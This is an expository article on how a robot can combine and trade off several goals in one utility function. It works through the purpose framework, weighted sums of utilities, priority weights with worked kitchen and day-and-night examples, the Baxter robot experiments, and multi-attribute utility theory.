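# Representing and trading off multiple goals in a robot's utility function

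## Goals, encodings and utility functions in robots

A utility function assigns a number to each possible situation, with higher numbers for more desirable situations. Decision theorists use these functions to describe how people choose, and engineers use them to build machines that make choices. A robot with a single task can often manage with something simpler, such as a list of steps and a test for whether the task is complete, but most useful robots have several goals at once. A household robot may have to sort fruit for its owner, keep its battery charged and explore the kitchen cupboards, and it must not hurt the people around it. These goals compete for the robot's arm, wheels and time.

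*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) provides one vocabulary for describing such a robot. It begins with the *purpose*, which is what a person wants from the robot, whatever its environment. For example, "some apples in a basket on the table" is a purpose. It doesn't refer to a particular kitchen or particular apples, and a robot with this purpose should be able to act on it in a house its designer never saw.

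### From the world to a number

A robot translates the state of its environment into a utility in two steps. The state at any moment includes everything from the position of each apple to the charge in the robot's battery, and the robot has no direct access to it. In the first step, cameras and other sensors turn the state into an observation, such as an image with many thousands of pixel values.

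A preference about apples is hard to express in terms of pixels, so a second function turns the observation into a point in an *encoding space*, a set of much more abstract descriptions. For the apples, Baldassarre and colleagues suggest a space with two dimensions, the number of apples in the basket and the basket's distance from the table. If the camera shows five apples in a basket on a chair one metre from the table, the encoding is (5, 1). It leaves out the colour of the chair and everything else about the room.

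The utility function works on these points. In the apple example utility should rise with the number of apples and fall with the distance. For a basket with room for five apples, a simple function that behaves this way is

u(n, d) = (n / 5) × (1 − d / 2)

where n is the number of apples, d is the distance in metres, and u is zero for any distance beyond two metres. A full basket on the table scores 1. Three apples half a metre away score 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. Even this toy function contains a trade-off: three apples on the table (0.6) rank above five apples on the chair (0.5). Whoever writes the formula has settled that question, perhaps without noticing.

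With the utility function in place, the purpose has an exact definition. It is the set of points in the encoding space whose utility is not zero:

P = {e in E : u(e) ≠ 0}

A single apple in a basket almost two metres from the table therefore belongs to the purpose, though only just. The set defines the situations in which the purpose applies, and the number measures how much it applies. Negative numbers mark things to avoid. In one scenario from Baldassarre and colleagues, a user gives a negative utility to approaching people at night, so the robot keeps away from them after dark and attends to its battery.

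In this definition, zero means indifference, and adding a constant to every value would change which points make up the purpose. In much of decision theory, the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, like the zero of the Celsius scale.

### How a goal gets its utility

A *goal*, in this vocabulary, is what a purpose comes to in one particular environment. It consists of the observations that the encoding function sends to points of the purpose, and each observation inherits the utility of its point:

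U(o) = u(enc(o))

Suppose the robot moves from a kitchen with a wicker basket and red apples to a canteen with a plastic basket and green ones. The two camera images may share almost no pixels. If both show three apples in a basket on the table, they both map to the point (3, 0) and have a utility of 0.6. The same step also works in reverse, from observations to the physical states of the canteen that produce them. The canteen therefore does not need a separate utility function.

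That convenience makes the robot's utility depend heavily on the encoding function. If the function counts tomatoes as apples, tomatoes get the same utility as apples. Anything the encoding leaves out has no effect on utility, so three bruised apples are worth as much as three sound ones, and breaking a glass on the way to the table makes no difference. The broken glass can only count if the robot has another purpose whose encoding space represents it. This is one reason a robot needs several purposes even when its main task is well specified.

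Baldassarre and colleagues call a robot purpose a *need* when the designer builds it in, and a *mission* when the robot acquires it during operation, usually from a user. Keeping the battery charged is a need, and its encoding space might also include the condition of the wheels and gripper. Collecting enough pictures of fruit to train an image classifier can also be a need, as can engaging visitors in a museum. "Fruit sorted into different containers" is an example of a mission.

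A mission takes its utility from the user's purpose. An alignment function maps each point in the mission's space to a point in the space where the purpose is defined, and the mission point is assigned the same utility as that point. The user's eyes and the robot's camera produce different observations of the same table, so the two have to agree on which states of the world fulfil the purpose rather than on the observations themselves. Baldassarre and colleagues allow for partial agreement, with which the robot may still be useful. Their equation describes what a successful mission would look like, but does not provide a way to obtain the utilities from the user.

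### Utility, reward, return and policy

Here, utility is a property of a situation. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, uses a related quantity, *reward*, that is easily confused with utility. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, describes the standard model, the Markov decision process. At each time step, the robot is in some state and takes an action. One step later, it is in a new state and receives a reward. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. This is the Markov property, and it requires the description of the state to include everything about the past that affects those probabilities.

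A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *return* is the total of the rewards over time, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

with γ between 0 and 1. The robot's learning problem is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

Sutton and Barto's example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. It distinguishes only two states, high charge and low charge. When the charge is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

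The rewards thus combine two goals, cans and charge, in one stream of numbers, and the −3 acts as an exchange rate between them. Suppose a search on low charge brings in two cans on average when the battery lasts, and none when it fails. If the robot looks only one step ahead, searching is better than going home, which earns nothing, as long as the risk of a flat battery is below 40 per cent. If the designer had picked −30 instead of −3 and left everything else the same, the tolerable risk would drop to about 6 per cent. Looking further ahead makes going home more attractive in both cases, since a full battery is worth something later.

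Baldassarre and colleagues distinguish a utility function, which usually rates one observed state, from a reward function, which can rate a change, meaning a state, the action taken and the state that followed. A robot can derive rewards from utilities in more than one way. It might receive a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, or the inherited utility of whatever it currently observes. The first scheme rewards the robot once for bringing the apples to the table, while the second, if it applies at every step, keeps rewarding it for as long as the apples stay there. Two robots with the same utility function can therefore learn quite different behaviour.

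### Robots that set their own goals

The designer of the can-collecting robot knew both goals beforehand and could weigh a rescue against a can. In open-ended learning, the designer can't do this in advance. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines a process as open-ended if, however long it has run, it will at some later time produce something that an observer considers new. In the robots the paper considers, the new things are goals. A robot might discover that a drawer opens, adopt "drawer open" as a goal and practise until it can open the drawer reliably. Intrinsic motivations drive this search. They are internal signals that respond to novelty, to errors in the robot's predictions or to improvement in a skill.

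Doncieux, Filliat and colleagues (2018) explained in *Open-Ended Learning* that if the tasks are unknown at design time, the designer cannot specify the right states, actions and rewards for the Markov decision process, and the robot has to construct them as it goes. They still assumed that each task would come with a reward from outside. Sigaud and colleagues object that designers cannot supply reward functions in advance for tasks they cannot anticipate. Purposes offer a way around this objection, because a person can set the utility over an encoding space before anyone knows which goals will get their utility from it.

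How much a designer can foresee depends on how much the robot decides for itself. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) describe a range from systems that find the best way to do an assigned task, through systems that also choose their own sub-goals, to robots assigned only to learn as much as they can. A definite purpose limits the situations such a robot will meet, but van Lier and colleagues argue that nobody can fully anticipate what it will learn, which makes it hard to identify the risks and design safeguards.

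If the robot follows only its intrinsic motivations, it may waste time on things no user cares about, or cause harm while exploring. Baldassarre and colleagues give the examples of searching a personal bag, breaking fragile objects while handling them and entering a forbidden room.

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) tested whether a purpose can focus this kind of exploration. The experiment used a simulated robot arm at a table with three coloured cubes and two boxes. A user gave the robot a spoken purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects", and a language model identified the relevant objects. During exploration the arm started near one of them, and its reward gave equal weight to reaching situations for which its predictive models made different predictions, being within 15 centimetres of a relevant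 object, and lifting it by at least 5 centimetres. The robot was then tested on 24 goals.

The new method did clearly better than two unfocused methods on goals involving the right cube, and it learned to pick the cube up and place it in a box, which the other methods had not begun to learn. It did somewhat worse on goals involving the other cube. The experiment was small, with three training runs per condition for the new method, but one would expect this pattern when exploration time is limited. The trade-off also arises early, since the reward already combined curiosity with the user's purpose, and weighting them equally was a decision about how much each should count.

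### The purpose framework since 2024

Most of this work is part of PILLAR-Robots, an EU-funded project that ran from October 2022 to September 2026. ISTC-CNR's *PILLAR-Robots* page lists the University of A Coruña in Spain, the Italian National Research Council, Sorbonne University and three other partners. The project aimed to build robots that can determine their own goals in places unknown at design time while still doing what their designers and users want, and to test them in food processing, educational entertainment, and industry and retail. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the partners had begun real-world testing by March 2025 and were working on ways to balance a robot's motivations.

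The first version of the framework, which appeared in March 2024, had three levels: people's purposes, the robot's inner versions of those purposes, called "desires", and the goals that fulfil those desires in a particular environment. It also listed five open problems for robots: acquiring desires that match human purposes, finding goals that fulfil those desires in new places, directing attention and exploration accordingly, deciding between conflicting desires, and cooperating with other robots on a shared purpose.

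Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) name the "autonomy-alignment problem" in the title of their paper, which they revised in April 2025 and renamed *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*. The problem is how to let a robot learn for itself while keeping what it learns and does in line with what people want. The revision uses "encodings" and "robot purposes" where the first version used "desires", although the old word still appears in the conclusion. The newer usage has since become established. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) divides robot purposes into needs and missions and gives each a drive, a number for how urgent it is.

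Specifying each of a robot's purposes better does not settle how to choose between them when they conflict. Each purpose has its own encoding space and utilities, and each may be sensible on its own. Suppose that at six in the evening the basket holds three of its five apples, the battery is at 15 per cent, there is a drawer the robot has never opened, and a child has just come to stand beside the table. The best action for the apples may be poor for the battery and dangerous for the child. The robot has only one body and can take only one next action, so it needs a rule for choosing that action.

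## One space and one utility function for all purposes

Before a robot can weigh apples against battery charge, it needs a description of its situation that includes both. The simplest way to get one is to write the encodings of all its purposes next to each other. In the kitchen at six in the evening, the apples have the encoding (3, 0), for three apples in a basket on the table, and the battery has the encoding 0.15. Curiosity about the drawer might take one number, which is 1 when the robot has something new in view and 0 otherwise. The child's safety might take another: the distance in metres between the robot's moving arm and the nearest person, with 1 standing for any distance of a metre or more, and also for an arm at rest. The situation is then a row of five numbers:

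(3, 0, 0.15, 0, 1)

The set of all such rows is the *combined encoding space*, which Baldassarre and colleagues call the motivational space. Mathematically it is the Cartesian product of the separate encoding spaces, meaning the set of all combinations that take one point from each:

E = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₘ

Here E₁ is the encoding space of the first purpose, E₂ is that of the second, and m is the number of purposes. The total number of dimensions is the sum over these spaces, so two for the apples and one for each of the other three purposes make five.

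Many of these combinations can't occur in a given kitchen. If the charger is at the far end of the room, the robot can't be plugged in and hold an apple over the basket at once. The combined space still includes such points, because the charger may be next to the table in another kitchen. The environment determines which points the robot can reach, but the space is the same in every house.

### Adding up the utilities

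With everything in one space, a single utility function can rank whole situations. The first version of the purpose framework left the form of this function open, although its example multiplied the utility of each purpose by a priority. In the 2025 revision, Baldassarre and colleagues write it as a weighted sum:

U(e) = w₁u₁(e₁) + w₂u₂(e₂) + … + wₘuₘ(eₘ)

Here e is a point in the combined space, and e₁ is the part of it that belongs to the first purpose, such as (3, 0) for the apples. u₁ is the utility function for that purpose alone. The *priority weight* w₁ multiplies u₁ before the addition, and U(e) is the utility of the whole situation.

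To apply this to the kitchen, suppose the battery's utility is simply its charge, and the drawer's utility is its 0 or 1. For the child, take the encoded distance minus 1, which gives 0 when the arm is still or far away and −1 when it touches her. Suppose also that the designer has chosen weights of 3 for the apples, 2 for the battery, 1 for the drawer and 10 for the child. The robot might then compare these options:

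| Option | Apples (weight 3) | Battery (2) | Drawer (1) | Child (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Add a fourth apple, with the arm passing 60 cm from the child | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Open the drawer | 0.6 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Recharge fully | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

The robot should recharge. Fetching an apple is worse than doing nothing, but only because of the large weight on the child's safety. If that weight were 1, fetching the fourth apple would bring the total to 2.2, slightly better than standing still. A weight penalizes a near miss but does not rule it out, which is why Baldassarre and colleagues also consider a strict hierarchy that puts safety first.

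The weights also imply exchange rates between goals. One more apple in the basket adds 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, to the utility, as much as a 30-percentage-point increase in the battery's charge. A designer who finds this exchange rate absurd can change the weights.

The sum can also be highest for a compromise. Suppose the child leaves the room. Fetching two apples fills the basket but leaves the battery at 5 per cent, for a total of 3.1. A full recharge still scores 3.8. If the robot has time to charge most of the way and then fetch one apple, it ends with four apples, 80 per cent charge and a total of 4.0. A robot that considered only its most urgent purpose would have no reason to choose this plan, because it is not the best plan for either purpose.

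### The set-point

Baldassarre and colleagues call the region of the combined space that the robot aims for the "set-point", a word also used for the temperature a thermostat is set to maintain. In the first version of the framework, they used the term in two senses. In the formal definition, the set-point consists of all points with nonzero utility, like a single purpose. In the captions to the example, it is the ideal point, where utility is highest.

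With a weighted sum, these senses differ. In the kitchen, almost every point has a non-zero total, because any charge in the battery is enough. A few points total zero only because opposing contributions cancel. If the battery is flat and the arm comes within 82 centimetres of the child, three apples contribute 1.8 and the child −1.8. The formal definition then treats the situation as one of indifference, even though two purposes conflict. The ideal point is therefore the more useful notion.

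In the kitchen the ideal point, which scores 6, is a full basket on the table, a full battery, something new to look at and nobody near a moving arm. Other positive weights would change the score but not the ideal point, since a sum is highest when each of its terms is highest. The weights matter because the robot usually can't reach the ideal point, and they determine which shortfall it accepts. Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate set-points with one robot that is curious and another that isn't. Under the weighted sum, a smaller positive weight on curiosity would not produce that difference, so the second robot needs a weight of zero or a different utility function.

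### What a sum leaves out

A function on the combined space can assign any number to any combination of encodings, so it does not have to be a sum. For example, an owner might want apples in the basket only if the robot has enough charge left to carry the basket to the door. An arbitrary function can express this by making the apples worthless when the battery is low. The weighted sum cannot express it, because in the kitchen a fourth apple adds 0.6 to the total at any level of charge.

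For two purposes, with a and a′ as points for the first and b and b′ as points for the second, every sum satisfies

U(a, b) − U(a′, b) = U(a, b′) − U(a′, b′)

This means that the gain from improving one purpose is the same however well the other is met. Decision theorists have worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to hold, and not all preferences meet them.

In exchange, the designer has far fewer numbers to choose. If each of four purposes has ten distinguishable levels, an arbitrary function needs a value for each of 10,000 combinations, while the weighted sum needs 40 utilities and four weights. A user can also add a fifth purpose without revising the other four, which matters for a robot that is given new missions after it leaves the factory.

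The restriction applies only between purposes. Within a single purpose, the parts can interact freely. For example, the utility function for the apples multiplies the number of apples by a factor for distance. How the designer divides the world into encoding spaces therefore determines which interactions the robot can represent.

Suppose a robot should visit a person by day and stay away at night. A visit should score 1 by day and −1 at night, and no visit should score 0 at either time. If "visit" and "time of day" belong to separate purposes, adding the purposes' utilities cannot produce these scores. The two situations without a visit score the same, so day and night must contribute equally, but then a visit must also score the same at both times. If one encoding space includes both the visit and the time of day, the utility function can list all four scores.

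### A robot that visits by day and recharges by night

Baldassarre and colleagues use this example to show how the weights are meant to work. In the first version of their scenario, the robot moves around a small grid world that contains a person and a battery charger. It has a need for energy, and the user gives it the mission of visiting the person by day. (It also has a social need for smiles, so a daytime visit counts twice.) The energy utility is zero unless the robot is touching the charger, where it is

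uₑ = 1 − b

with b as the battery level from 0 to 1. Reaching the charger with a battery at 30 per cent therefore scores 0.7. A successful visit scores 1.

The 2025 revision attaches priority weights to this competition. The mission's weight is first 10 and later 5, the weight on energy is 2, and visits at night get a negative utility. With the utilities of the first version, and −1 for a night visit, the totals are:

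| | Mission weight 10 | Mission weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| With the person by day | 10 | 5 |
| With the person at night | −10 | −5 |
| At the charger, day or night | 2 × (1 − b), at most 2 | 2 × (1 − b), at most 2 |

At night, the robot recharges and keeps away from the sleeper, as intended, because visiting them always scores below zero and the charger never does.

The revision gives two values for the mission's weight at night, 10 and zero, one in the text and the other in a figure caption. A weight of 10 gives a penalty of 10 for disturbing the sleeper, but a weight of zero removes the penalty, however negative the utility, because the weight multiplies penalties as well as rewards. With a weight of zero, a robot with a low battery would still go to the charger, but a fully charged one would have no reason to leave the person alone. The revision also prints the energy need's symbol beside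 the 5 that belongs to the mission and describes the energy utility in two conflicting ways, so the table above is a reconstruction.

In the scenario the robot also recharges during the day, but these weights don't produce that behaviour. The mission's weighted utility is 5, while that of energy is only 2 even when the battery is empty. A robot that compares the immediate utility of the two places will therefore stay with the person until its battery dies. Lowering the mission's weight from 10 to 5 changes none of its choices. For the robot to leave at 20 per cent charge, the mission's weight would have to be below 1.6, or the weight on energy above 6.25. Changing the shape of the energy curve doesn't help as long as the curve stays below 1, because the weighted energy utility can then never exceed 2.

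One remedy is for the robot to plan ahead. Suppose the day has 20 time steps, a full battery lasts ten, the charger is one step away and charging takes two. A robot that stays with the person until its battery is flat gets ten steps of visiting, worth 50 at a weight of 5 per step. If it leaves after eight steps, recharges and returns for another eight, it gets 16 steps, worth 80, so it should recharge during the day.

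In that calculation, though, the weights don't change which plan is chosen. The plan with the recharge would also score higher with a mission weight of 10, by 160 to 100, or with no weight on energy at all, because recharging lets the robot make more visits. The separate energy need matters only when the robot doesn't look far enough ahead or faces circumstances its plans don't cover.

The alternative is an energy utility that can rise well above 1 as the battery runs down. Suppose that at the charger it is

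uₑ = (1 − b) / b

This equals 1 at half charge, 3 at a quarter and 9 at a tenth. With a weight of 2 on energy, the robot prefers the charger to a visit worth 10 once the battery falls below one sixth, or about 17 per cent. When the mission's weight drops to 5, the threshold rises to two sevenths, or about 29 per cent. Lowering the mission's priority now makes the robot recharge earlier, as one would expect. The drawback is that the energy utility no longer fits the range from 0 to 1. A weight on energy that grew as the battery drained would give the same behaviour, since only the product of weight and utility enters the sum.

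### The same problem on a physical robot

Some of the same researchers had already run into this problem in practice. In *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020) gave a two-armed Baxter robot the job of assembling parts on a table. Two people came by at random times, one to check the parts and one to collect them. The robot relied on its cameras, so the researchers used the light in the room as its "energy". The light slowly faded, and the robot could restore it by pushing a lamp switch.

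Each need had a drive between 0 and 1, which the robot multiplied by a fixed weight. Among the goals that suited the situation, it pursued the one with the highest activation rather than adding the weighted drives together.

Romero and colleagues tried seven sets of weights in four scenarios, each lasting 400 time steps, with neither visitor, one of them, the other, or both. In the three sets where assembly outweighed light, the room became too dark for the robot to continue, and it assembled two parts, none of which were checked. Where assembly outweighed satisfying people, the robot ignored the visitors. The researchers settled on weights of 1.0 for light, 0.95 for people and 0.85 for assembly.

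The failures resemble the visiting scenario, where the weights were 5 and 2. Because every drive is limited to 1, a survival need with a smaller weight than the task can lose even at its most urgent. The successful weights are quite close together, so the current state of each drive can affect the outcome. When the robot had just finished a part and its assembly drive was low, it switched on the lamp as soon as the light began to fade. At other times it waited until the light drive had overtaken the others, and twice it broke off while a visitor was there.

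Romero and colleagues concluded that only the order of the weights matters, not their exact values. Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021) reached the same conclusion in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, using a Baxter robot that adjusted its own weights and had drives that were either satisfied or not. If drives are all-or-nothing and the largest weighted drive wins, the order of the weights does determine which drive wins.

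In a weighted sum of graded utilities, the order of the weights doesn't by itself determine what the robot does. Weights of 10 and 2 have the same order as 5 and 2, but with the steep energy utility, the two pairs send the robot to the charger at different levels of charge. Several purposes with lower weights can also outweigh one with a higher weight, as 0.85 and 0.95 together outweigh 1.0. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change what the robot does, but any other change to the weights might.

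### Changing the weights and leaving the utilities alone

A robot's circumstances change during the day. It may work for one user in the morning and another in the afternoon, or a child may come into the room. Baldassarre and colleagues argue that the robot should respond by changing its priorities, not its utility functions. In their account, each utility function ranks the points within one purpose, such as three apples against five, while the weights set how much the apples matter compared with the battery.

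The effects of changing a utility function support this division. Halving all the utilities for the apples is equivalent to halving that purpose's weight. Adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change how the robot ranks its options at that moment. Any other change alters the trade-offs within the purpose, for example by making the basket's distance matter more compared with the number of apples in it, and the user should decide those trade-offs. A robot low on charge may have good reason to postpone the fruit task, but not to change how its user values a basket on a chair.

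In the 2021 experiment, Romero, Bellas and Duro tried something close to this policy. Their robot's weights all began at 0.5, and it could try new ones every 500 time steps. Halfway through the 20,000 steps, the task changed from assembling parts to assembling them and showing them to a supervisor. The drive functions stayed the same, and Romero and colleagues report that the robot adapted the relative strengths of its drives to the new task. The experiment involved only three drives and compared the adaptive weights only with weights fixed at 0.5.

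But the policy can't cover every change. A positive weight makes a whole purpose count for more or less, but it can't turn a visit from good to bad after dark. In the day-and-night scenario, the user does this with a negative utility. This is consistent with the argument if the user makes the change, because that revises the purpose, and the robot's mission inherits the revision. On this reading, people set the utilities and the robot's arbitration adjusts the weights.

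### What the weights mean

The separation also requires weights that mean something by themselves. In the weighted sum they don't, because for any positive number k

w × u = (w / k) × (k × u)

The kitchen robot gives the apples a weight of 3 and a utility between 0 and 1. Another designer might let the utility run from 0 to 5, so that it equals the number of apples on the table, and use a weight of 0.6. The two robots would always behave identically. But someone who compared each robot's apple weight with the battery's weight of 2 would conclude that the first robot values apples more than charge and the second values charge much more than apples.

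A weight measures how important a purpose is only if all the utilities are scaled by the same convention, for example that the largest absolute value of each is 1. *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (2006) applies this principle to a robot's conflicting goals. It represents them as drives, keeps the levels of the drives comparable and adapts their priorities separately.

Baldassarre and colleagues offer the range from 0 to 1 only as an example, and the first version of their scenario goes outside it. The user gives night visits a utility of −10, while recharging scores at most 1. A utility of −1 with a weight of 10 would have had the same effect. The user has in practice set a priority through a utility function, which the separation is supposed to prevent.

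Even with a common convention for scaling utilities, rescaling one goal can change how the robot trades it off against another. Suppose the owner buys a basket that holds ten apples, and the designer rescales the utility so that a full basket still scores 1. Each apple is then worth half as much as before, so the robot will give up an apple for 15 percentage points of charge instead of 30, even though the weights haven't changed.

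The zero point of each scale also matters if the weights can change. With fixed weights, the robot makes the same choices whether the child's safety runs from −1 for contact to 0 for a safe distance, or from 0 to 1. But suppose the robot raises the weight on safety from 2 to 10 whenever a child is present, in line with a suggestion from Baldassarre and colleagues. On the first scale, standing still at a safe distance scores 0 whether or not a child is in the room. On the second, it scores 10 with a child in the room and 2 without. A robot that plans ahead would then have a reason to seek out children, purely because their presence raises the weight on a positive number.

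The choice of zero also determines which points belong to a purpose. The natural zero for harm is no harm, but the choice is less obvious for a battery. If an empty battery scores 0 and a full one 1, the purpose includes every level of charge except empty. If a full battery scores 0 and an empty one −1, it includes every level except full. Both scales rank the levels in the same order, and nothing about the battery favours one scale over the other.

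### Reading the weights

One advantage of the weighted sum is that a user can read and correct the trade-off between fruit and charge, because it is a short list of numbers and formulas. In a policy that a neural network has learned from rewards, the same trade-off is spread over thousands of parameters or more.

In the 2026 system from Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues, language models turn a user's request into such a list. For the purpose of arranging a red and a green apple by colour, it contains four missions:

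| Mission | Weight | Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple in hand | 0.2 | Zero when the gripper holds something at the red apple's position |
| Red apple on the right | 0.4 | max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the red apple's position across the table |
| Green apple in hand | 0.6 | Zero when the gripper holds something at the green apple's position |
| Green apple on the left | 0.8 | max(0, x − 0.5), where x is the green apple's position |

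An expert could check in lists like this one whether the weights were appropriate and whether each drive reached zero under the right conditions. That would be much harder with a learned policy.

The weights increase down the list because the researchers' prompt gave later missions higher weights, to reflect the order of the task. This doesn't mean that the user cares four times as much about the green apple's final position as about picking up the red one.

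The drives are also on different scales. An empty gripper adds 1 to the drive for having an apple in hand, and any distance adds more. If positions on the table run from 0 to 1, the drive for placing an apple is never more than 0.5. Suppose the robot multiplies weights by drives, as the Baxter did. While its gripper is empty, having the green apple in hand scores at least 0.6 and placing it on the left scores at most 0.4, even though placing it has the largest weight on the list. This makes sense because the robot has to pick up the apple before it can place it, but nobody could have predicted it from the weights alone.

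## When the utilities of separate goals may be added

A robot that adds its utilities treats a fourth apple as worth the same at every level of charge. Only some owners would agree with that. Multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision theory that deals with several goals, covers which preferences a sum can represent and which need another formula. Peter Fishburn proved many of the results about sums in the 1960s, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned the theory into a working method in their book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

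A robot seldom knows exactly how an action will turn out, so the theory starts with *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a short list of consistency conditions for choices between lotteries. Anyone whose choices meet these conditions acts as if maximising *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

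*Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) explains what the utility numbers mean. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, an outcome has a utility of 0.7 when the person would just as soon have it for certain as take a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst.

### A test with two lotteries

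Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver a parcel and also finish the evening with a full battery. Compare two lotteries:

- Both or neither: a fair coin decides whether the robot achieves both goals or fails at both.
- Exactly one: a fair coin decides which goal the robot achieves, and it fails at the other.

Each goal has a 50 per cent chance of success either way. If success at a goal scores 1 and failure 0, and the weights are w₁ and w₂, the expected utilities are

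Both or neither: ½(w₁ + w₂) + ½ × 0

Exactly one: ½w₁ + ½w₂

These are equal whatever the weights, so a robot with a weighted sum has to be indifferent between the two lotteries.

A hospital may not be indifferent between a gamble with even odds of achieving both goals or neither and one with even odds of achieving only the first or only the second. If either failure means calling in a porter for the night, the hospital would choose "both or neither", because only that gamble offers a chance of avoiding the expense. If its staff can cope with one failure but not two, it would choose "exactly one". No weighted sum of the two goals' utilities can represent either preference, because every such sum rates the two gambles equally.

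Fishburn (1965), in *Independence, Trade-Offs, and Transformations in Bivariate Utility Functions*, used indifference between even-chance gambles of this kind to define independence, and proved that the utility function is then a sum. The proof is short. Let (x₀, y₀) be a reference outcome with a utility of 0. For any other outcome (x, y), compare an even chance of (x, y) and (x₀, y₀) with an even chance of (x, y₀) and (x₀, y). If the person is always indifferent, the two expected utilities match, and doubling them gives

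U(x, y) = U(x, y₀) + U(x₀, y)

The right-hand side has one term that depends only on x and one that depends only on y.

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, extended the result to any number of goals and gave an example in which he expected it to fail. One gamble gives an even chance of earning $5,000 in each of two years or $100,000 in each. The other guarantees one year at $5,000 and one at $100,000, in random order. Fishburn suspected that many people would prefer the second gamble, which always includes a good year. He thought indifference between such gambles was more reasonable when the goals are of different kinds. The parcel and the battery are also of different kinds, but the porter's wages connect them.

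The proof also relies on outcomes such as (x, y₀), which the environment may rule out. If some combinations are impossible, a person can be indifferent in every even-chance test even though no sum of separate utilities fits their preferences. The test then needs lotteries with more outcomes. A robot's combined encoding space includes even the impossible combinations, but its owner may struggle to say how good those would be.

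### Three kinds of independence

Indifference in this test is the strongest of three conditions that Keeney and Raiffa distinguish. The weakest is *preferential independence*, which concerns only outcomes that are certain. A pair of goals is preferentially independent of the others if the trade-offs between the two stay the same whatever the levels of the others. For the hospital robot, speed and quietness might be preferentially independent of battery charge but probably not of the time of day, since most people would give up more speed for quiet at three in the morning.

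With at least three goals, and every pair preferentially independent of the rest, some sum ranks all certain outcomes correctly, given some technical conditions. But the same sum can rank lotteries incorrectly. For example, suppose an owner's utility is y × z, where y and z are positive scores on two goals. The sum log y + log z ranks certain outcomes in the same order as the product. An even chance of (0.9, 0.9) or (0.1, 0.1) has an expected utility of 0.41, while an even chance of (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9) has an expected utility of 0.09. The expected sum of logarithms is the same for both lotteries. Abbas calls a function that only has to rank certain outcomes a value function, and uses "utility" only for one whose average ranks lotteries.

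A goal is *utility independent* of the others if choices between lotteries on that goal alone don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, Panchal's lecture slides following Keeney and Raiffa's book, lists questions an analyst might ask a fire department. If the second ladder truck takes six minutes to arrive, what guaranteed arrival time for the first truck is as good as an even chance of one minute or five? What if the second truck takes eight minutes? If the answer changes, the first truck's arrival time is not utility independent of the second's.

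Finally, goals are *additively independent* if choices between lotteries depend only on the probabilities for each goal taken separately, not on which successes occur together. Additive independence implies utility independence, which implies preferential independence, but neither converse holds.

| Condition | Utility function it permits |
|---|---|
| Every pair preferentially independent, with three or more goals | A sum that ranks certain outcomes, but perhaps not lotteries |
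| Each single goal utility independent | A multilinear function, with a term for each goal and each combination of goals |
| Every group of goals utility independent | A multiplicative function or a sum |
| Additive independence | A sum |

The multilinear function needs 2ⁿ − 1 constants for n goals, which means 15 for four goals and 1,023 for ten. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) calls the task of specifying them "quite daunting". Analysts therefore often use a multiplicative function or a sum even when they have evidence that neither is quite right.

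Checking every group of goals would also be laborious, but *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) gives a shorter test for three or more goals. It is enough for one goal to be utility independent of the rest, and for each pair containing that goal to be preferentially independent of the remaining goals. This requires as many assumptions as there are goals, and each concerns either a trade-off between two goals or a lottery on one. According to the abstract of *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, decision makers can reasonably be expected to judge whether such assumptions suit their problem.

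### The multiplicative form

The multiplicative function is

1 + kU = (1 + k k₁u₁)(1 + k k₂u₂) … (1 + k kₙuₙ)

Each uᵢ runs from 0 to 1, and so does U. Each constant kᵢ plays the part of a weight. The extra constant k describes how the goals interact, and the designer doesn't choose it separately. When every goal is fully met, U and all the uᵢ equal 1, so k has to satisfy

1 + k = (1 + k k₁)(1 + k k₂) … (1 + k kₙ)

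For two goals the solution is k = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂). Suppose the hospital gives the parcel and the battery 0.4 each. Then k = 0.2 / 0.16, or 1.25, and multiplying out the brackets gives

U = 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂

The last term is a bonus for achieving both goals. "Both or neither" now has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, or 0.5, while "exactly one" has an expected utility of 0.4, whichever way the coin lands. The robot therefore prefers "both or neither", as a hospital that needs both goals achieved would want.

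If the hospital raises both constants to 0.6, k becomes about −0.56 and the last term becomes −0.2u₁u₂. "Both or neither" is still worth 0.5, but "exactly one" is worth 0.6. A positive k means the goals complement each other, and a negative k means they can partly substitute for each other. If the constants add up to exactly 1, k is zero and the function is a plain sum.

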